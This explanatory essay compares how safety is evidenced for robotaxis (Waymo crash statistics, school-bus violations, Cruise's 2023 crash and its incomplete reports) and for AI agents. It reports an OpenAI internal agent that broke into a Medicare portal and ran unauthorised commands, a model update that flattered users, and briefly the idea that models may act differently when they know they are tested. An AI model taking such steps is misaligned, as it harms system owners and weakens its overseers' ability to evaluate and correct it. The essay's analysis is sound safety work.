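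Waymo answers the second point by noting that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Waymo's measured safety advantage in San Francisco depends on the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without giving extra weight to its busiest districts. The two estimates also cover different periods. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco by Waymo's method, and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method.

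When Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of every severity, the reduction in San Francisco was only 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain this. In the study's data, injury crashes made up 53% of recorded human-driver crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if San Francisco's police seldom record minor collisions.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks the record without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they must become a smaller share of the total. The results point in the same direction as Waymo's. The method also works for companies that publish no mileage, though it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

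Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers, who include people who are drunk, speeding or reading messages. Streetsblog's headline calls the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo compares its software with an alert, sober driver in simulated conflicts, but there is no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and sober. The average driver is still a useful benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since the city needs to know what they would replace. An engineer looking for faults should expect better driving than that.

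Waymo's favorable crash record covers a narrow range of driving. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). IIHS's president called them safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the study's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026).

### Deaths

There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

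The longer record is more encouraging but still inconclusive. At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would include about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately but counts them among crashes with serious injuries or worse. Its figures imply three such crashes, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. Zero would be good evidence of an improvement, but an average human fleet would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Six is probably too high a benchmark, because Waymo's cars spend so much time on slow streets. Waymo also leaves a crash out of its count of serious crashes until it obtains the police report.

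Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. It may be able to soon, because a large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. If its cars' true death rate were 80% below RAND's rate for human drivers, Waymo would have an 87% chance of demonstrating a lower rate within about 580 million miles. At its early 2026 pace, it would reach that distance in less than two years.

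Waymo adds together miles from many versions of its software and hardware, while the RAND calculation assumes a single, unchanging car. More driving does not remove this difference. Waymo defends pooling the miles by pointing out that recent versions account for most of them and that vehicle-safety researchers often pool different makes of a technology. Pooling is a fair way to measure what the programme has done for road safety so far, but a poor way to approve a new update, which might contain a fault that no earlier version had.

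### Simulation and the search for failures

Engineers can learn more from each mile by choosing which situations to test. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the software might crash in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. That would mean one crash every 10 million miles, and ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take 30 million miles on the road without such a crash. In a simulator, engineers can skip the uneventful driving and run 3,000 cut-ins, which give the same assurance if none ends in a crash.

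The saving depends on the simulated cut-ins being like real ones and on the engineers knowing how common real ones are. If the engineers assume a dangerous cut-in every 10,000 miles but one happens every 1,000, the crash rate could be ten times the test's estimate.

Engineers also search for corner cases, the rare situations in which a system is likely to fail. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) reviews ways to find and generate them. A search program might vary a pedestrian's speed, clothing and starting point until the car hits her. This finds faults efficiently but does not measure how often they will matter, because the program looks for the worst combination rather than a typical one. If it finds no faults, the car may be safe or the search may have been poor.

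Waymo offers simulation as partial evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This is a good test of whether the software avoids human mistakes, but the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it cannot include the ones that only software would cause. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software lost track of which way a pedestrian was walking when it reclassified her as a bicycle, a mistake no human driver makes. Also, once the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recording no longer shows what everyone else would have done, and the simulation has to rely on a guess.

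Simulation can also become misleading when engineers reuse scenarios. If they repair the software until it passes the same 3,000 scenarios, a perfect score shows only that it can handle those. Testing whether it has improved more generally requires scenarios they did not use during the repairs. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and similar methods but expected uncertainty to remain, so they also wanted pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

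### A million tasks without a failure

The same formula applies to an AI agent. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its agent deletes a customer's data in fewer than one in a million tasks. Three divided by one in a million is three million, so the agent must complete about three million tasks without deleting any customer's data. Software can run many tasks at once, so a popular agent may reach three million tasks sooner than cars can drive 275 million miles. But the formula holds only if the trials are failure-free, independent and representative, and each condition is harder to meet for an agent than for a car.

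A trial is failure-free only if no failure happened, including one that nobody noticed. A crash leaves damage, and the law requires Waymo to report it. But an AI agent might send a private file to the wrong person or write code with a security flaw, and nobody might find out for months. If the company's checks catch only half of such failures, it needs six million trials with no detected failure instead of three million. If the checks always miss one kind of failure, no number of trials can rule that kind out. A single failure raises the requirement from three million trials to about 4.7 million, and if the company repairs the agent, it has to start again to make a claim about the new version.

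Trials that are easy to repeat may not be independent. A developer could write 3,000 tasks and run each a thousand times, for three million runs. But if the agent fails because of something in the task, repeating the task adds little information. Even if the agent never failed, the developer could say with confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks, because the test sampled just 3,000. Waymo's cars also pass the same junctions repeatedly, but the traffic, light and pedestrians change each time, whereas a test designer has to create that variety.

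Trials are representative if they have the same mix of tasks as real use. Waymo nearly meets this condition in the cities where it already operates, because its evidence comes from the service itself, but its record may not hold for snow in a new city. Users of an AI agent can change the mix by asking for new things, even if the company doesn't choose to expand. Some will look for failures on purpose, and an attacker who finds an input that is one in a million in ordinary use can use it every time. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which would make even a well-chosen set of tasks unrepresentative.

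Companies could gather test data from real use, as Waymo did, which is defensible when each failure does limited harm. Waymo could put cars on the road without proof about their death rate because a single crash would injure only a few people, and everyone else could still respond. The same approach is unacceptable when the first failure would be catastrophic, because the evidence would come only when the harm occurred.

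### A fault that every copy shares

A fleet's average crash rate is most informative when failures are independent. One human driver falling asleep doesn't cause others to do the same. But Waymo's cars run the same software, so a single problem, such as a faulty map update, a citywide power cut or an attack on the company's network, may make all of them fail on the same day.

At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives 200 million miles a year would have about 134 injury crashes a year. If some event happened on average once in ten years and made every car crash and injure someone, it would add 3,000 crashes per decade, or 300 a year, and more than triple the true long-run rate. Yet the fleet could drive for several years without such an event, and its crash record would look excellent and show no trace of the problem.

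More cars do not help much here, because doubling the fleet doubles the miles but does not give the event more years in which to occur. The evidence has to be counted in years, so a few years of service count as only a few years even if the fleet drives hundreds of millions of miles. Showing with 95% confidence that such an event happens less than once a decade takes 30 event-free years, which is three divided by the yearly rate of 0.1.

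A crash rate also misses faults that are shared across a fleet but have not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, but a crash rate would include those violations only if a car hit someone.

AI agents have this problem more severely, because a company may run very many copies of one model at once. If a certain phrase in an email makes the model reveal private files, every copy that reads the email may reveal them. Three million successful tasks without that phrase would not reveal the fault. Developers can test suspected triggers directly, and they can release each update to a small share of users first, so that they can find new faults before every copy has them. A trial release only exposes faults whose triggers occur during the trial.

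## Waymo and school buses: checking that a repair worked

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo found a cause and fixed it, but its cars kept passing buses, and a year later federal officials were still trying to determine whether the repair had worked.

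### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. A television station showed a video of it, and NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. The agency thought there had very likely been similar incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

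The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and had documented 19 Waymo violations by 20 November. In one, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

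Waymo had already traced some of the violations to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. It described the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from holding up "priority vehicles" such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car off to clear the road.

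The older feature hadn't caused this problem before the predictions changed. Engineers testing only the new predictions could have found them more accurate on average and still missed the problem, because it came from how another part of the software used them.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an urgent update that made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. This repair is more reliable than correcting the predictions, since it should work even when a prediction is wrong. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. All of them already had the update, so the recall only put the defect and its remedy on the federal record.

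### Violations after the repair

On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, Austin recorded its 20th violation. The district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025) that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo passed. Education Week (2026) reported that the total had reached 23 by late January and that the NTSB had opened its own investigation. Another Waymo passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

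On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the November update worked. NHTSA gave a count rather than a rate, and the period after the repair was longer than the roughly two months in which the August fault was widespread. If the cars had passed ten buses a month for two months before the repair and four a month for six months after it, most of the violations (24 out of 44) would have come after the repair, even though it cut the rate by 60%. People may also have looked harder for violations once the story was in the news. To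 calculate a rate, investigators need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA had asked Waymo for this figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

We can test Waymo's reply with the same rule of three that applies to crashes. Austin's 19 violations occurred over about 13 weeks of school, or roughly 1.5 a week. After n weeks without a violation, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n a week.

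| School weeks without a violation | Rate is below | Reduction this demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 a week | None |
| 10 | 0.3 a week | 80% |
| 20 | 0.15 a week | 90% |
| 100 | 0.03 a week | 98% |

Even if no Waymo had illegally passed a school bus in the two weeks after the update, that would have been no evidence of an improvement. A clean record over the roughly 20 weeks of school between late March and early November 2026 is good evidence that the cars now pass far fewer buses, provided that the district's cameras caught violations and the police kept issuing citations. It is little evidence that the November 2025 update worked, because Waymo's cars kept passing buses for four months afterward.

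One likely reason is that the violations had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it repaired, all of them between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had 19 violations by 20 November, so Waymo had not linked at least seven of those to the fault. A car has to recognise the bus and its signals, decide to stop, and stay stopped until the signals go off. The update addressed one way a car can fail to stay stopped.

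Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, asks when a company should stop operating because it knows that its cars are breaking the law. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars. Waymo has answered such criticism by pointing to its low crash rate. That is a reasonable defence of the service as a whole, since some passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers who crash more often. It is a weaker reason for refusing to suspend service for a few hours a day in one school district while engineers worked on a known fault.

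### The wrong answer on 12 January

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was travelling east along East Oltorf Street in Austin. A school bus on the other side of the road had stopped to pick up children. The NTSB pieced together what followed, partly from video, in its preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

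1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, and a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and so did the car behind.

Human drivers therefore drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing traffic prompted the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB's preliminary report gives the order of events but does not attribute the question to the traffic.

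The November update may well have worked in this case, because the car stayed where it was until a person told it that the signals were off. The children getting on the bus still faced the same danger as if the update had failed. An investigator who counted only violations would record a failed repair, while one who looked only at the software might record a success.

The car waited for its answer, but the answer was wrong, and the NTSB has not yet determined why. If the cause was an unclear picture, asking a second person might not help much. Suppose staff misread one active school bus in every 200. If two people's mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000 cases. But if both see the same unclear image, the second is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

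A better safeguard would let a staff member's answer make the car more cautious but not less. Once the software had detected flashing red lights, the car would stay put until they went off, whatever the staff member said. The drawback is that a car would sometimes wait a long time beside a broken-down bus, the kind of obstruction Waymo had tried to prevent with its feature for priority vehicles. NHTSA has asked Waymo what criteria its software and staff use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about remote assistance across the industry.

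### When every car asks at once

Three weeks before that morning in Austin, remote assistance had failed in San Francisco for a different reason. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited too long for an answer.

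City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes using Waymo's data, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though one car could account for several stoppages. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

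At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which reproduces the messages.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose 50 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day with 40 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises requests to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 100 cars every minute and reaches 1,000 after ten minutes. The last car in it will wait another ten minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. The company could not have foreseen this from a normal day's figures, because waiting times stay short until requests exceed what the staff can handle.

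Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Cummings, the former federal safety adviser, wants the government to require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo had set up its confirmation checks during its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. More staff would help, but a company can't employ enough people for every emergency, so it also has to decide beforehand when to reduce confirmation requests or take cars off the road.

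Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Writing for Stanford CIS, he suggests that this is hard to clear if the company treats each car independently, because staff may need to move one particular car before the rest can go. Staff could respond correctly to each car's request for help and still leave the street blocked.

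### Seven cars in one road closure

In 2026, Waymo also had trouble with freeway roadworks, and twice its cars repeated a mistake that Waymo had tried to correct. In April, several of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the roadworks or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

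Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated the software in June. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another closure, on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show it had corrected the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities and said that the recent roadworks incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

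The seven cars in the May closure ran the same software, so an engineer estimating how often it fails may have to treat their entries as little more than one observation, even though each car was a separate danger to road workers.

Shared software does make it easier to respond. Waymo owns all its cars and updated every one within 12 days in November 2025, without having to persuade other owners. It can also close a road to the whole fleet after the first car makes a mistake there, if somebody notices in time.

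Waymo released the August software gradually, but this did not expose the school-bus problem before most of the fleet had the update. Wide deployment came in mid-September, nearly a month after the initial release, and the first violation that Waymo has attributed to the fault occurred on 22 September.

Waymo took a different approach to flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed, and drove into it. That day Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. It was still working on a permanent repair when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May.

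Checking that a car stayed off a certain road is much easier than checking that it will drive well there. But keeping cars off flooded roads works only as well as the company predicts where floods will happen. CBS News reported that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

### Correcting a chatbot after release

OpenAI faced some of the same problems in April 2025, when it had to correct GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained in early May what it thought had gone wrong.

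The fault arose in a similar way to Waymo's. OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users' approval was also a proxy reward, because people can like an answer that is bad for them.

OpenAI's repair was easier to check than Waymo's because OpenAI mostly went back to the previous version, which its engineers already had experience with, whereas Waymo had written new software and had to find out how it behaved. But going back did not prove that the older model was free of flattery, and OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for it. It is also harder to agree on whether a reply is flattering or merely kind than on whether a car in a video passed an extended stop arm.

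Human feedback also misled OpenAI. Some expert testers said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to good test scores and to a trial in which users liked the new version. The staff member in Michigan gave a wrong answer that sent one car past a bus in Austin, whereas users' ratings helped to train a model that OpenAI then released to everyone. Collecting more ratings would not have corrected a preference that many users shared.

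The GPT-4o case offers no evidence about overload, because the model did not wait for a person to approve its answers. AI agents that send difficult decisions to a central team could overload that team. If a widely used website changed its login page, thousands of copies of an agent might ask for help within minutes. Most of them could wait more safely than a car in a junction, but an agent that stopped halfway through moving a company's records might leave the records in a worse state than if it had never started.

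Like Waymo's August release, OpenAI's update exposed everyone who used it to the same fault. OpenAI could withdraw the updated model in about a day because it ran on servers the company controlled. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded, because they can keep running the faulty version.

Outsiders could check the two repairs in different ways. The Austin school district's buses had cameras that did not depend on Waymo, so the district could tell that violations were continuing. ChatGPT's users could publish their own conversations, but only OpenAI could see how common the flattery was across all of them. Independent researchers could have asked the model a fixed set of questions before and after the correction, but they would have needed to know about the fault and have access to the faulty version during the few days it was in use.

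## Cruise's 2023 crash and the duty to report

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators relied on Cruise to tell them what its car had done, whereas Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because its buses had cameras. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, but it came up in only one of the four briefings they arranged for officials that day.

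Cruise, which General Motors (GM) largely owned, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to explain the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a regulatory filing. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but none of the regulators. Stanford CIS describes Exponent as known for working with defendants and notes that its analysis is heavily redacted.

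### Two collisions and a pullover

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

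The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its software had tracked both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for the possibility that the collision would throw her into the Cruise car's lane. The car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph and began to brake only a quarter of a second before it hit her.

Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. Its own timings leave room for doubt. The car travelled roughly 23 metres between the two collisions, but a car going 17.6 mph that takes a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres. This assumes that the software would brake hard in response to a collision in the next lane, which seems a sensible requirement.

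The car's response to the collision is harder to defend. The software had to classify the collision, and it located the impact from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

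After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact like this one, it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject its position. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never tracked them.

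The car stopped after 20 feet because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

Cruise's software lost track of the woman, as Uber's had lost track of a pedestrian in Tempe. Exponent found that the changes in how Cruise's software labeled her made no difference to the pullover. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, but it located her incorrectly. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but only if the software has correctly identified what the car hit and where. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

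### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a chat channel that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about this before the company met with any regulator.

| Officials | What happened on 3 October | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed during a 10:30 a.m. meeting, and nobody mentioned the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
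| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which permits driverless cars | Nobody mentioned the dragging at an 11:30 a.m. meeting; the two sides disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which permits paid rides | Cruise did not mention the dragging in a phone call; the two sides disagree about whether it offered the video | 19 October |
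| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly at 3:30 p.m., and officials asked why the car had moved | During the meeting |

The fourth briefing, for the mayor's office, also passed without any discussion of the dragging.

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at the NHTSA meeting and wait for questions. Before the meeting, a company lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue". But the engineer showing the video had a poor internet connection, and he paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed. People at the meeting recall him saying, or agreeing, that the last thing anyone would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, and nobody added that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

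The written reports were worse, because a bad connection can't explain what they left out. Cruise left them largely to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. A week later, he asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, especially the pedestrian. One said no, meaning only that he had heard nothing about her medical condition. The paralegal then told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise sent the agency three crash reports, and only the last, filed on 3 November after pressure from GM, mentioned the dragging.

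Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after its communications staff knew otherwise. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early reports that had blamed Cruise for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a San Francisco politician.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. But staff recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM. Ten months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

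The silence mattered for safety as well as honesty, because a regulator that knew about the dragging could have decided for itself on 3 October whether Cruise's cars should stay on the road. That day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should take the cars off the road until they had a repair. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept operating without a repair for another three weeks.

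### The price of the omission

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that its cars might not respond safely in crashes involving pedestrians and that the company's omission had kept the department from judging the danger in time. The DMV said it had learned about the car's second movement from another government agency.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations in every city and recalled 950 cars. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

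Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in fines, a small amount for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. It paid the CPUC $112,500, after first offering $75,000, and paid NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under its agreement with prosecutors.

Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm. It never resumed driverless rides, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash may not have been decisive. Candour might not have saved the permits either, since one of the DMV's two reasons was the car's behaviour. But companies now know that California can shut down their service if they leave something out when disclosing a crash.

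### The Standing General Order

NHTSA could punish the omission under its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars and Level 2 driver assistance. Before the order, the agency often had to learn of crashes from news reports and complaints. The order applies if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It also covers prototypes on public roads, as FleetOwner noted.

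At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment described in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) gave them five days to report some less serious ones. Cruise also had to update its first report after 10 and 30 days.

The order requires a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. Some Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel they thought they had to describe only the collision itself. That reading is hard to defend, because the order also covers what happened afterwards.

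NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and no longer have to report a self-driving car's crash if its only consequence is property damage of $1,000 or less. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the amendment significantly eases some duties but keeps the order's basic structure.

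A longer deadline could give companies time to gather the facts. Cruise filed its first report about 17 hours after the crash, and the person who wrote it did not have them. But five days is a long time to leave a dangerous fault on the road, and Cruise's second report repeated the omission despite the extra time. Requiring an early notice and then a correction would allow for both speed and accuracy, provided that someone who knows the facts has to sign the correction.

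The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. When the agency sought to extend the reporting, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reports essential to its work.

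NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that might reveal a defect, which can lead to a recall. A handful of similar crashes may be enough. The reports are much less useful for comparing companies, because the order does not require mileage. If one company drove 60 million miles and reported 60 crashes, and another drove one million and reported six, the second crashed six times as often per mile. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage.

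Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. A company whose cars send back data after every impact will learn of crashes that another company would hear about only if a customer complained, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. NHTSA adds that some companies had reported driver assistance as self-driving software, and vice versa.

Finally, the order covers crashes but not near misses. If a Waymo passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the company does not have to report it. Two weeks after the San Francisco crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which it had learned about from social media.

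### Reporting laws for frontier AI

Three laws create similar duties for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required reports on the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

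| Law | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order, for comparison | A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days | NHTSA | Over $20,000 per violation per day |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
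| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

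The American AI laws set a much higher threshold than the rule for cars. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. NHTSA requires a report even if a crash only breaks one cyclist's wrist. A low threshold produces many routine reports, but it also lets an agency notice a fault while the harm is still small, which matters most if the eventual harm could be irreversible.

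### An agent in a Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what such a threshold can miss. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. It had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

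The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It then read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
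|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency first read the email | 84 |
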